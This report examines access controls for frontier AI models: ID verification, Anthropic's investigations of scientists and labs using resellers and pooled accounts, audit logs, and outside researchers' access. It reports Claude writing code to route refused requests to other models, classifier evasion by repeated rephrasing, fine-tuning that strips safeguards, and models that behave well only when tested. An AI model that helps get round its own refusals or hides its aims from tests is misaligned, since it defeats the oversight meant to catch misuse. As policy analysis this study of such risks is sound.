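The choice is hardest for people who need anonymity, such as someone investigating their own government's spyware, who may not want a record connecting their name to the work. Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID and selfie images, that Anthropic does not copy them to its own systems, and that it shares verification data outside its partners only when the law requires it. This may reassure people worried about advertising or AI training, but it won't reassure someone who fears a court order. TechRadar reported that Anthropic's request for IDs had already worried some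 users.

Neither company's instructions describe a way for individuals to get access anonymously. A researcher might avoid showing Anthropic an ID by joining an approved organisation, since Anthropic requires documents only from the applicant, not from each user. The organisation would still have to know who the researcher was and accept responsibility for the work.

### No figures on results

Anthropic and OpenAI don't say on their programme pages how many people have applied, been refused or won an appeal, or how many verified users have abused their access. Anthropic says only that high demand is delaying its Red Team reviews. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the real error rates are higher or lower than those in the example.

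The companies could publish some figures without helping attackers, such as refusals by country and the share of refused applicants they later approved on better evidence. A high share would suggest that the first check was turning away honest people. A count of known abuse would be harder to interpret, because a low count could mean either that verified users behave well or that the companies rarely catch those who don't.

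## Scientists behind reseller accounts, and what logs revealed

Anthropic has published much more about people who never applied for verified access. Its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five investigations of scientists who used Claude for research that could also help someone develop biological weapons. The scientists got around the company's regional restrictions, in some cases through resellers. Anthropic learned a good deal about what they were doing from stored conversations and account records, but these did not establish whether any of the scientists meant harm, and Anthropic does not claim that any did.

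### Five investigations

Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. Its main automatic safeguard was a classifier, a program that checks requests for prohibited content and can block them. The five cases were:

| Research | Who was using Claude | Stated purpose | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Virologists on a platform that served dozens of life scientists | A grant application to study altered forms of the virus | The classifier blocked the application, but Claude later helped edit related work |
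| Bird flu | A researcher with credible institutional ties | Studying how the virus adapts to mammals | Only the weakest models helped, mostly with clerical tasks |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes mpox | One customer of a reseller | A grant application from a state-associated laboratory, focused on weakening a virus | Drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | New painkillers and antidepressants | Helped, largely without interruption |
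| Toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Mostly medical research | Helped, largely without interruption |

The chikungunya investigation began in May 2026, when the classifier blocked the grant application. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians but placed the work at a military institute, so Anthropic's staff looked further. They found a platform that gave scientists in unsupported countries access to American models. If Claude refused a request, the platform could send it to another company's model. Claude had written much of the code for this, because the developers described the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. This was plausible, since models do refuse many harmless biology requests.

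Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The platform's scientists kept accessing Claude through other companies.

Anthropic says less about what first drew its attention to the other accounts. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, from a country Anthropic does not serve. The orthopoxvirus application came through an account that handled tens of thousands of messages in a few days for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic linked the account's operator to a group of accounts it had already banned.

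The classifier let most of the venom and toxin work through by design. It is meant to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were experts studying new compounds. But the toxin researcher asked Claude to keep progress reports vague about which agents the work involved, which may have been concealment or ordinary caution about unpublished results.

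Anthropic had evidence that the venom and toxin researchers had broken its location rules, and it banned them for that. It had no proof of a harmful purpose. The same work at a university in a supported country would not have broken those rules.

### What the requests could not show

Anthropic concludes that highly technical requests do not reliably show what a user intends, because the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. Even a user who answers sincerely about the purpose of the work could be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

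Outside experts disagreed about how alarming the cases were. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, read the report before its release and called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models. Volz quoted him in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, an article for *The New York Times*. Weber's description goes further than the evidence. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that the company did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya research, though he found a military institute's involvement concerning.

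Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more sceptical. He told Gounder (*Anthropic report*, 2026) that all the pathogens were current public health threats, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. The US military also funds research on diseases that threaten its troops. Koblentz accepted that disguised access can be a sign of a secret programme, but said it could equally come from scientists who want the best tools for their careers. To judge a project, he would look at the researcher's publications, the institution, the funding and any evidence that the country has an active weapons programme.

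A company would collect much of this when vetting an applicant. But these scientists could not have applied openly, because Anthropic offers no service where they work. An honest virologist and a weapons developer would both have had to hide their location, so a hidden location is weak evidence of which one is using the account.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Gounder points out that the company did not say how many. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity for its report, so the five published cases are a poor guide to what scientists usually do with disguised access.

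### Thousands of accounts

AI companies that wanted to copy Claude used the same kind of disguised access as the scientists. Anthropic attributes such copying, or distillation, to seven Chinese laboratories. It gives the most detail on five:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude in 2026 | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million, May to July | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million, May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
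| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million in 14 days in July | Some shared with Alibaba |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 in 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

Banning accounts did not stop Alibaba for long. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000, the traffic quickly moved to another.

Many of the accounts could have passed for ordinary customers. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts during its ten-day operation, which is fewer than six a day per account if it spread them evenly. Anthropic could recognise the operation only by finding what connected the accounts.

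Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes similar methods used against several providers. A group linked to China tried to register premium accounts automatically, and another group combined accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in a shared service. Google warns that pooling can hide individual users' behaviour from safety monitoring, and advises providers to look for the network infrastructure that pooling services use. This supports Anthropic's general account of the market in disguised access but does not confirm the accusations against particular laboratories.

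### What an audit log records

A provider's audit log can contain the user's prompts and the model's answers, as well as account records such as the email address, the payment method and where the user connected from. Account records helped Anthropic link the orthopoxvirus account to a reseller, but the company needed the prompts and answers to learn that a customer was applying for a grant.

Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has required business customers to let it keep content from its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos series, for 30 days. Consumer plans already had retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains who can see the content:

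- Automated systems look for signs of harm, including patterns across many requests.
- Employees cannot read conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in controlled circumstances, such as when the software flags something.
- A second log, which the reviewers cannot alter, records each time they do so.
- Anthropic deletes the content after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

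If a customer uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the stored content stays with that provider.

Anthropic keeps the content because some misuse is visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets an answer. Suppose a classifier wrongly lets through 1% of such attempts, independently of one another. An attacker who tries 200 versions then has about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^200). A classifier that examines each request separately cannot detect the repetition, which is obvious in a log.

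Logs can also show that a stated purpose is false. Anthropic found a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses. Requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches looked routine. In emails to suppliers, the manager presented the buyer as working for an unnamed research organisation. But in briefings to a superior, also written with Claude, the manager openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

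A scientific project may take years, so thirty days of logs cover only a small part of it. Unless the software flags something early, a reviewer who becomes suspicious in the sixth month can read only the most recent part of the work.

### Where the log fails

Under zero data retention, classifiers can still block a request as it arrives, but the provider keeps no earlier requests to compare it with. The chikungunya platform used a zero-retention service to hide its scientists' requests, but its developers also used reseller accounts outside that service, which is probably how Anthropic learned so much about them.

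The 30-day rule does not close this gap, because it applies only to the models that could give the most help. All five biology cases involved Anthropic's less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which eligible customers can still use with zero data retention. A platform like this one could therefore continue much as before.

Resellers cause a different problem, because the provider has the content but attributes it to the wrong person. The log of the orthopoxvirus account mixed the work of more than a dozen strangers, so investigators who read one customer's grant application could not assume that the next message came from the same laboratory. Stolen credentials have the same effect. In one criminal case, hackers used a company's stolen key to Claude for about three weeks, and the log would have shown their requests under that company's name.

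When Anthropic detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can now require the user to prove their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. Like its verification programmes for security work, this check identifies the account holder but not everyone who uses the account.

### Whose secrets are in the log

Scientists have good reasons not to want a company to store their conversations. A grant application contains ideas that a competitor could use, and a draft paper may contain results that nobody else has seen. Anthropic's report outlines several unpublished projects without naming the scientists, because identifying them could expose them to harm, but specialists in a small field might still recognise a colleague's work.

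Anthropic also sees intelligence value in the logs. It says that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" that can help defend against biological threats, and that early insight into their work could inform policy or, in extreme cases, law enforcement. It shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with government authorities. Using logs this way may be justified when the danger is serious, but a scientist who asks Claude for help with a paper is unlikely to expect it.

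Some people whose words were in Anthropic's logs had not chosen to use Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One engineer who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi revealed internal code and working passwords from several Chinese companies. Anthropic described the incident in its report without naming the engineer.

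A reseller may be an even worse place for confidential work. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts to train its models. MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, ran a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect transcripts. A biologist who used a reseller to hide from Anthropic could therefore have given an unpublished hypothesis to someone free to sell it.

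Researchers testing whether Claude's safeguards can fail may send hundreds of similar requests, just as an attacker would. If the software flags those requests, Anthropic's reviewers could read findings about their own company's model before publication and decide whether the account was abusive. Nothing in the report suggests that Anthropic has used its logs against critics. But after Facebook suspended the accounts of the Ad Observatory's researchers, other researchers may not want to depend on a company's restraint.

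The report is also Anthropic's account of its own customers and competitors, and outsiders cannot check it against the logs. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusions because the cases support its arguments for retaining data and for restricting powerful models to trusted users. Weber and another outside expert, the microbiologist Susan Monarez, reviewed the report in advance, but that is different from examining the conversations behind it. In Anthropic's favour, the report includes some embarrassing facts, such as the operator's quick return and Claude's help with code to get around its own refusals.

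Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic for publishing the cases but stressed that its efforts were voluntary. Another company could find the same things and stay silent. Providers could let an independent auditor read a sample of flagged conversations and report how often the provider had interpreted them correctly, though they could not publish users' prompts the way OpenSAFELY publishes a record of the jobs it runs.

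### Storing the log elsewhere

Anthropic's 30-day rule was a problem for banks, hospitals and law firms, which often have duties of confidentiality. OpenAI saw an opportunity, and in August 2026 it said it could monitor its most advanced models safely without retaining business customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the two approaches.

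OpenAI calls its method Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer's keys can decrypt. Software looks for patterns across related interactions. If it finds a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity but does not see the conversation. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content to appeal.

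Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers helped to design it. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of activity and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system entered public beta in November.

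This should work well for a bank that wants to know if a criminal has stolen an employee's login, but it would work badly if the customer ran something like the chikungunya platform, because the warnings about the platform's users would go to its operator. OpenAI's design has an advantage in that case because OpenAI also gets a signal and can close the account.

According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic offers eligible organisations zero data retention on the Fable models until they can move to the new system, but only for their own internal business applications. That should exclude resellers. But Anthropic also lets the companies behind certain products built on Claude extend the option to their own business customers, so it has to rely on those companies to know who their users are.

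An independent third party, such as a university archive, could hold the log instead. It might keep the encryption keys and release a conversation only if the provider showed good reason to suspect misuse. This would make it harder for a company to read its critics' work, though the archive would be an attractive target for thieves. Cloud providers already store some of the content, but they also sell access to the models, so they are not neutral.

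Hardware could reduce the need to trust whoever runs the monitoring. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes using confidential computing and attestation, the same techniques that let an outside institute test a model without seeing its weights. Customers could then verify which program was reading their data. Tetali lists appeals among the unsolved problems. A biologist whom the software wrongly flagged might have to show OpenAI the unpublished work that the system was supposed to keep private.

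Individual researchers have fewer choices. Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use its Mythos-class models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. OpenAI offers zero data retention only to eligible API customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Unlike a large bank, which can keep its conversations under its own control, a scientist with a personal subscription has to accept the provider's terms or use a less capable model.

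## Outside safety researchers and the frontier laboratories

Many safety studies need only a model's answers, and someone who lied to get that access would gain little. But studies of a model's safeguards or internals need access that could also help an attacker or a competitor. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standing programmes for outside researchers mostly pay for ordinary use of their models. Deeper access goes to a few evaluators and government institutes, largely on the developer's terms.

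### How much access a study needs

Bucknall and Trager examined 66 AI safety papers from 2020 to early 2023 to see what access researchers had used. They sorted the papers into four fields:

| Field | Papers | Used only an API | Access the work depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (measuring a model's abilities and behaviour) | 15 | 5 | Answers in bulk, sometimes fine-tuning |
| Robustness (resistance to attacks and unusual inputs) | 7 | 1 | Output probabilities, fine-tuning, the signals that adjust a model in training |
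| Alignment (making models do what people want) | 19 | 0 | Fine-tuning, sets of related models to compare |
| Interpretability (explaining how models work inside) | 25 | 0 | Reading and changing the model's internals |

Researchers at AI companies wrote 37 of the papers, and 26 of those studied only the company's own models. Academics wrote 18, and 10 of those relied on models with public weights.

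Researchers also need information about the model. Eight of the 12 researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed complained that companies' interfaces left out important facts. One published study attributed a model's behaviour to a training method, but its author later learned from several sources that the company had not used that method on the model. Answering such questions takes a company little work, but disclosing even a model's size can give rivals a target.

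Charnock and colleagues sort the access that outside evaluators need into three levels. At the first level, evaluators see a model's answers and written reasoning before release, and can test a version that does not refuse requests. The second adds output probabilities and unrestricted fine-tuning, and the third adds full access to the internals. These levels are for testing dangerous abilities, so some other safety research needs less access than the first level provides.

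### Measuring bias in answers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model treats job applicants differently because of their names. She sends it the same CV under two names and counts how often it recommends an interview for each. If the true rates are 50% and 52%, she needs about 9,800 answers for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. She also needs the company to keep the same version of the model available, because an update halfway through would spoil the comparison.

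Output probabilities would save her most of this work. If the model answers only "yes" or "no", she can read the chance of each from a single request per name. She would still have to try many different CVs before drawing a general conclusion.

A dishonest applicant would gain some free credits and answers that any paying customer could buy. The applicant might use the answers to train an imitation of the model, but a limit on credits would keep their number small. Output probabilities are more sensitive. Charnock and colleagues warn that these can reveal details of a model's design, but the company could reduce this risk by showing only the probabilities of the words the researcher asks about. Little here depends on the applicant's honesty, so a long review of the stated purpose would be a waste of time.

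### Testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning

Another researcher wants to know whether customers could remove a model's refusals by training it on their own examples. Earlier experiments suggest they could. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites one team that undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing, and another that removed a closed model's protections through the company's own fine-tuning service.

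The researcher must be able to submit training examples that the company would normally block, but she does not have to use the altered model herself. The company could train a copy on her examples, ask it a fixed set of dangerous questions, tell her what share it refused, and then delete the copy.

If the company instead let applicants use the altered copy freely, a dishonest applicant would get a capable assistant that no longer refused to help with an attack. With scores alone, he would learn only which training examples disable the safeguards. He could still use those examples if he can buy fine-tuning elsewhere, but the company would learn about them at the same time and could block them.

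Showing an honest researcher only a refusal score also limits what she can learn, because the score would not show whether a model that stops refusing gives useful answers. A vetted reviewer could read the answers for her. Alternatively, the company could train a model to refuse questions about something harmless, such as gardening, and let her try to undo that training. She could then read every answer, but her results might not apply to the company's real safeguards.

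### Looking for hidden aims

A third researcher wants to know whether a model has hidden aims. Its answers cannot settle this, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during tests. She could record the model's internal activity while it gives answers known to be honest or dishonest, and train a small program, called a probe, to distinguish the two from that activity. She could then run the probe on new conversations. To check whether the activity the probe detects affects the model's behaviour or only correlates with it, she would alter that activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

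She may be able to do this without seeing the raw numbers. Bucknall and Trager point out that researchers can train a probe on internal values they never see, and can switch off part of a model without reading it first. One of their interviewees thought that such work could map a model's structure without revealing exact values. Another warned that it would still reveal the number and size of the model's components. The National Deep Inference Fabric already runs similar experiments remotely, but on models with public weights.

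A dishonest applicant might be working for a competitor that wants those design details. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to internals could in extreme cases help someone reconstruct some of the weights. An attacker could also look for changes to the model's internal activity that stop it from refusing requests. The company therefore has good reason to vet this applicant, keep a log and limit what leaves its servers.

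In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. In 2023 one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees was fairly confident that no interpretability method was ready to support firm claims about safety. Companies could have argued then that white-box access would do little for safety, but that argument weakens as the methods improve.

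### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, which last 12 months and cover only its publicly available models. According to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must belong to a research organisation or a non-profit that does research, in a country where OpenAI offers its API. Staff check that the proposal fits the programme and that the applicant and institution are legitimate. These checks seem enough for a small grant that gives no special access.

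OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter and takes another four to six weeks to issue credits, so a researcher who just misses a review may wait about four months. Researchers who change universities have to apply again.

The programme invites research on how models work internally and how people could misuse them, but it does not offer access to the models' internals or relax the usage rules. Safety researchers who receive a warning or lose their account have to appeal through the help centre, and those studying misuse are the most likely to need to.

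OpenAI's newer and much larger programme, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, is for scientists who want to use AI in their own work. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI Will Provide Free AI Models To Select Researchers*, reported that it would start with 10,000 participants, and OpenAI plans to expand it to 100,000. R&D World describes it as providing model access, training and hands-on support.

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) reports that Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program also awards credits. The company offers separate credits for scientific projects and has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for verified research groups. Approval under its Life Sciences Verification Program normally lasts a year, or about six months for high-risk work.

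### Ten routes to access

Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, wanted to know what happens after a company or agency awards access. She collected the public terms of 15 programmes on 19 September 2026 and kept the 10 that met her criteria. AI companies ran six of these, a public agency ran one, and universities or a consortium ran three. With an AI model's help, she coded each programme's terms twice, keeping the two passes separate:

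| What the public terms show | Programmes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| State who may apply | 9 |
| Admit only certain types of institution | 5 |
| Give no duration for the access | 6 |
| Report no measure of use or results | 7 |
| Do not say who is responsible for how the access is used | 5 or 7, depending on the pass |
| Do not establish a clear path from award to intended use | 8 or 9, depending on the pass |

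Both passes found only three hidden requirements for institutions, though Lavinda had expected many. The programmes were usually clear about who could apply but much less clear about what happened next. Some reported how many awards they had made, but Lavinda did not count this as a measure of use.

She also followed one award at a US university, where she was the principal investigator. She had received a workspace for 25 people, but university policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data. The system created a ticket, but she had received no substantive reply 18 days later, or by the time she published the study.

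The study is small and covers mostly American programmes. The totals in the last row of the table are close, but the detailed answers from the two passes matched for only five of the ten programmes. That row also includes unclear cases, so it doesn't show that eight or nine programmes blocked anyone. The university case shows that an award can get stuck, but not how often. Lavinda was also the person waiting, though she reports only dated documents and accuses no one of impropriety.

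Lavinda suggests that programmes publish the share of awards that researchers use, how long they take to start and whether they are still working after, say, 90 days. These figures would help companies find honest researchers who got stuck, but checking whether people used the access for their declared purpose would require reviewing logs or published results.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

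Government testers have also lost access to new models. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them.

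Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that Anthropic had already withheld another model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. A US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners. The official also said the US wanted to go first "because they're American companies".

Nobody had suggested that the institute would misuse the models or had lied about its purpose. Companies had voluntarily let it test their models, so it had no right to insist on access when the White House objected. The following month, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request. The withdrawal let companies resume sharing models with the institute before release, but did not require them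 to.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit that assesses the risks of AI, has had unusually deep access to Anthropic's information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, was a fairly light initial review that relied only on the company's internal report. The three agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the report's public version had led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

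Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove any part of it. The reviewers say that Anthropic removed nothing, and that after its comments they made only minor changes and did not change their conclusions.

On 15 October, shortly before the review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and office space. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

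Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted evidence.

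In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold in July. Readers can see this disagreement but can't check all the evidence. Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

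In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the writer Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify some METR employees from reviewing Anthropic.

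METR's criticisms suggest that these ties have not silenced it, but its independence currently depends on Anthropic's willingness to let a critic stay.

### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives evaluators somewhat firmer terms. Companies that sign it must provide "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues say the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

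The code also requires companies to give evaluators the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, along with its written reasoning, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators probably need similar access before release. Under the code, appropriate access may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code does not specify which methods meet each standard. Charnock and colleagues think their three levels correspond to these standards, but acknowledge that others could read the code differently.

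They consider the second level, which includes fine-tuning, "clearly within reach" for leading companies. If they are right, a signatory would struggle to argue that it is impractical to give evaluators more than a model's answers. But the code's terms apply to evaluators assessing systemic risk, so they would not help the bias researcher whose account OpenAI suspended.

### Legal protection for good-faith research

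A safe harbour protects researchers who follow certain rules from punishment for their work. It could be a company's promise not to sue them or close their accounts, or it could be a law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practice. Several of the paper's authors have an interest in the proposal because they work for organisations that assess AI companies. But Facebook's suspension of the Ad Observatory's researchers showed that independent researchers need protection at least as much.

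A safe harbour that depended on motives would have the same weakness as a purpose declaration. If a company had to accept claims of good faith, an attacker caught trying to bypass a safeguard could say they were doing research.

The rules could depend on researchers' conduct instead of their stated purpose. Researchers could register the account they plan to use, report any flaw promptly and keep dangerous answers private. An attacker could register and then secretly share dangerous answers, so the company should not have to switch off its safeguards for everyone who registers. It would promise only not to punish honest attempts to test those safeguards. An attacker who posed as a researcher might then delay a ban, but would not get a less restricted model.

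### Letting someone else choose

A company has a reason to turn away researchers who might embarrass it. Bucknall and Trager suggest letting someone else decide who gets access, either a board that is independent of the company's own research or a separate organisation that mediates between developers and researchers. Brundage and colleagues would also make auditors disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and require waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit.

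The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a similar concern about the US government. Under a June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for identifying the most capable models and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres do not depend on AI companies for money, because their agreements with the government restrict other work. The paper also proposes that a federal standards agency publish criteria for the government's "trusted partner" programme.

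Independent selection can still fail honest applicants, as the slow vetting of researchers under the EU's Digital Services Act shows. Bucknall and Trager also warn that a central body could break competition law, make it harder to enter the field, or strengthen the largest AI companies. A government body might reject a study for political reasons.

Sending every request to an independent panel would therefore be a mistake. Companies could publish simple conditions for studies that need only a model's answers, and approve anyone who meets them. The panel could concentrate on requests for fine-tuning or access to model internals, and hear appeals from researchers whom a company refused. It would need a deadline for decisions and the power to make companies comply with them.

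### Access that narrows as models improve

*MAIAM* proposes sorting AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use and download the least capable. Researchers and businesses would register to use more capable ones, under stricter controls as the risk rose. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable, through a controlled interface. A regulator would place each system in the highest tier indicated by any of four factors: its abilities, its autonomy, the field where people use it, and its declared use and safety record.

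This limits the role of a stated purpose. A developer could not get a powerful system into a lower tier by declaring that it was for education, so a falsely stated purpose could not by itself open a dangerous model to the public.

Some of the problems that safety researchers study appear only in the most capable models. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's 12 interviewees gave the example of abilities that smaller models lack. If access narrows as capability grows, fewer outsiders can study the models whose failures could do the most harm.

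*MAIAM* responds with a separate class of access for auditors and people who test safeguards, covering both upper tiers. This exception is necessary, but someone would still have to decide who qualifies. If the class admitted only established evaluators, a university researcher with a new method would be no better off. The tiers would work better if the regulator also considered what each study needed. A university team could then get a score from the most powerful model without qualifying for unrestricted use of it.

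### The case for open weights

When a model's weights are public, researchers don't have to apply for access. They don't have to state a purpose, wait for a quarterly review or worry that the company will close their account. They can inspect the internals, keep the same version for years and let others repeat their experiments. *MAIAM* also lists private use on local computers, adaptation to neglected languages and less dependence on a few companies as benefits. It notes that a 2024 US government report found too little evidence to justify restrictions on open weights, though it recommended preparing to act if the risks grew.

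*MAIAM* nevertheless opposes publishing the weights of the most capable models, because nobody can take them back, as Meta found with LLaMA. Attackers can also get published weights without lying about their purpose, and the developer's safety tests of the original model are weak evidence that the versions other people make from it are safe.

This objection is strongest for a model with a dangerous ability that no published model has. It is weaker for a model no more capable than those people can already download, since releasing it adds little to what attackers can do. A company could therefore publish its older models once other published models had overtaken them, after checking that they offered no special help with weapons or cyberattacks. Researchers who want to test fine-tuning or look for hidden aims could develop their methods on those models without asking permission. They would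 still need the company to give them access to its newest model to find out whether it has the same problems.
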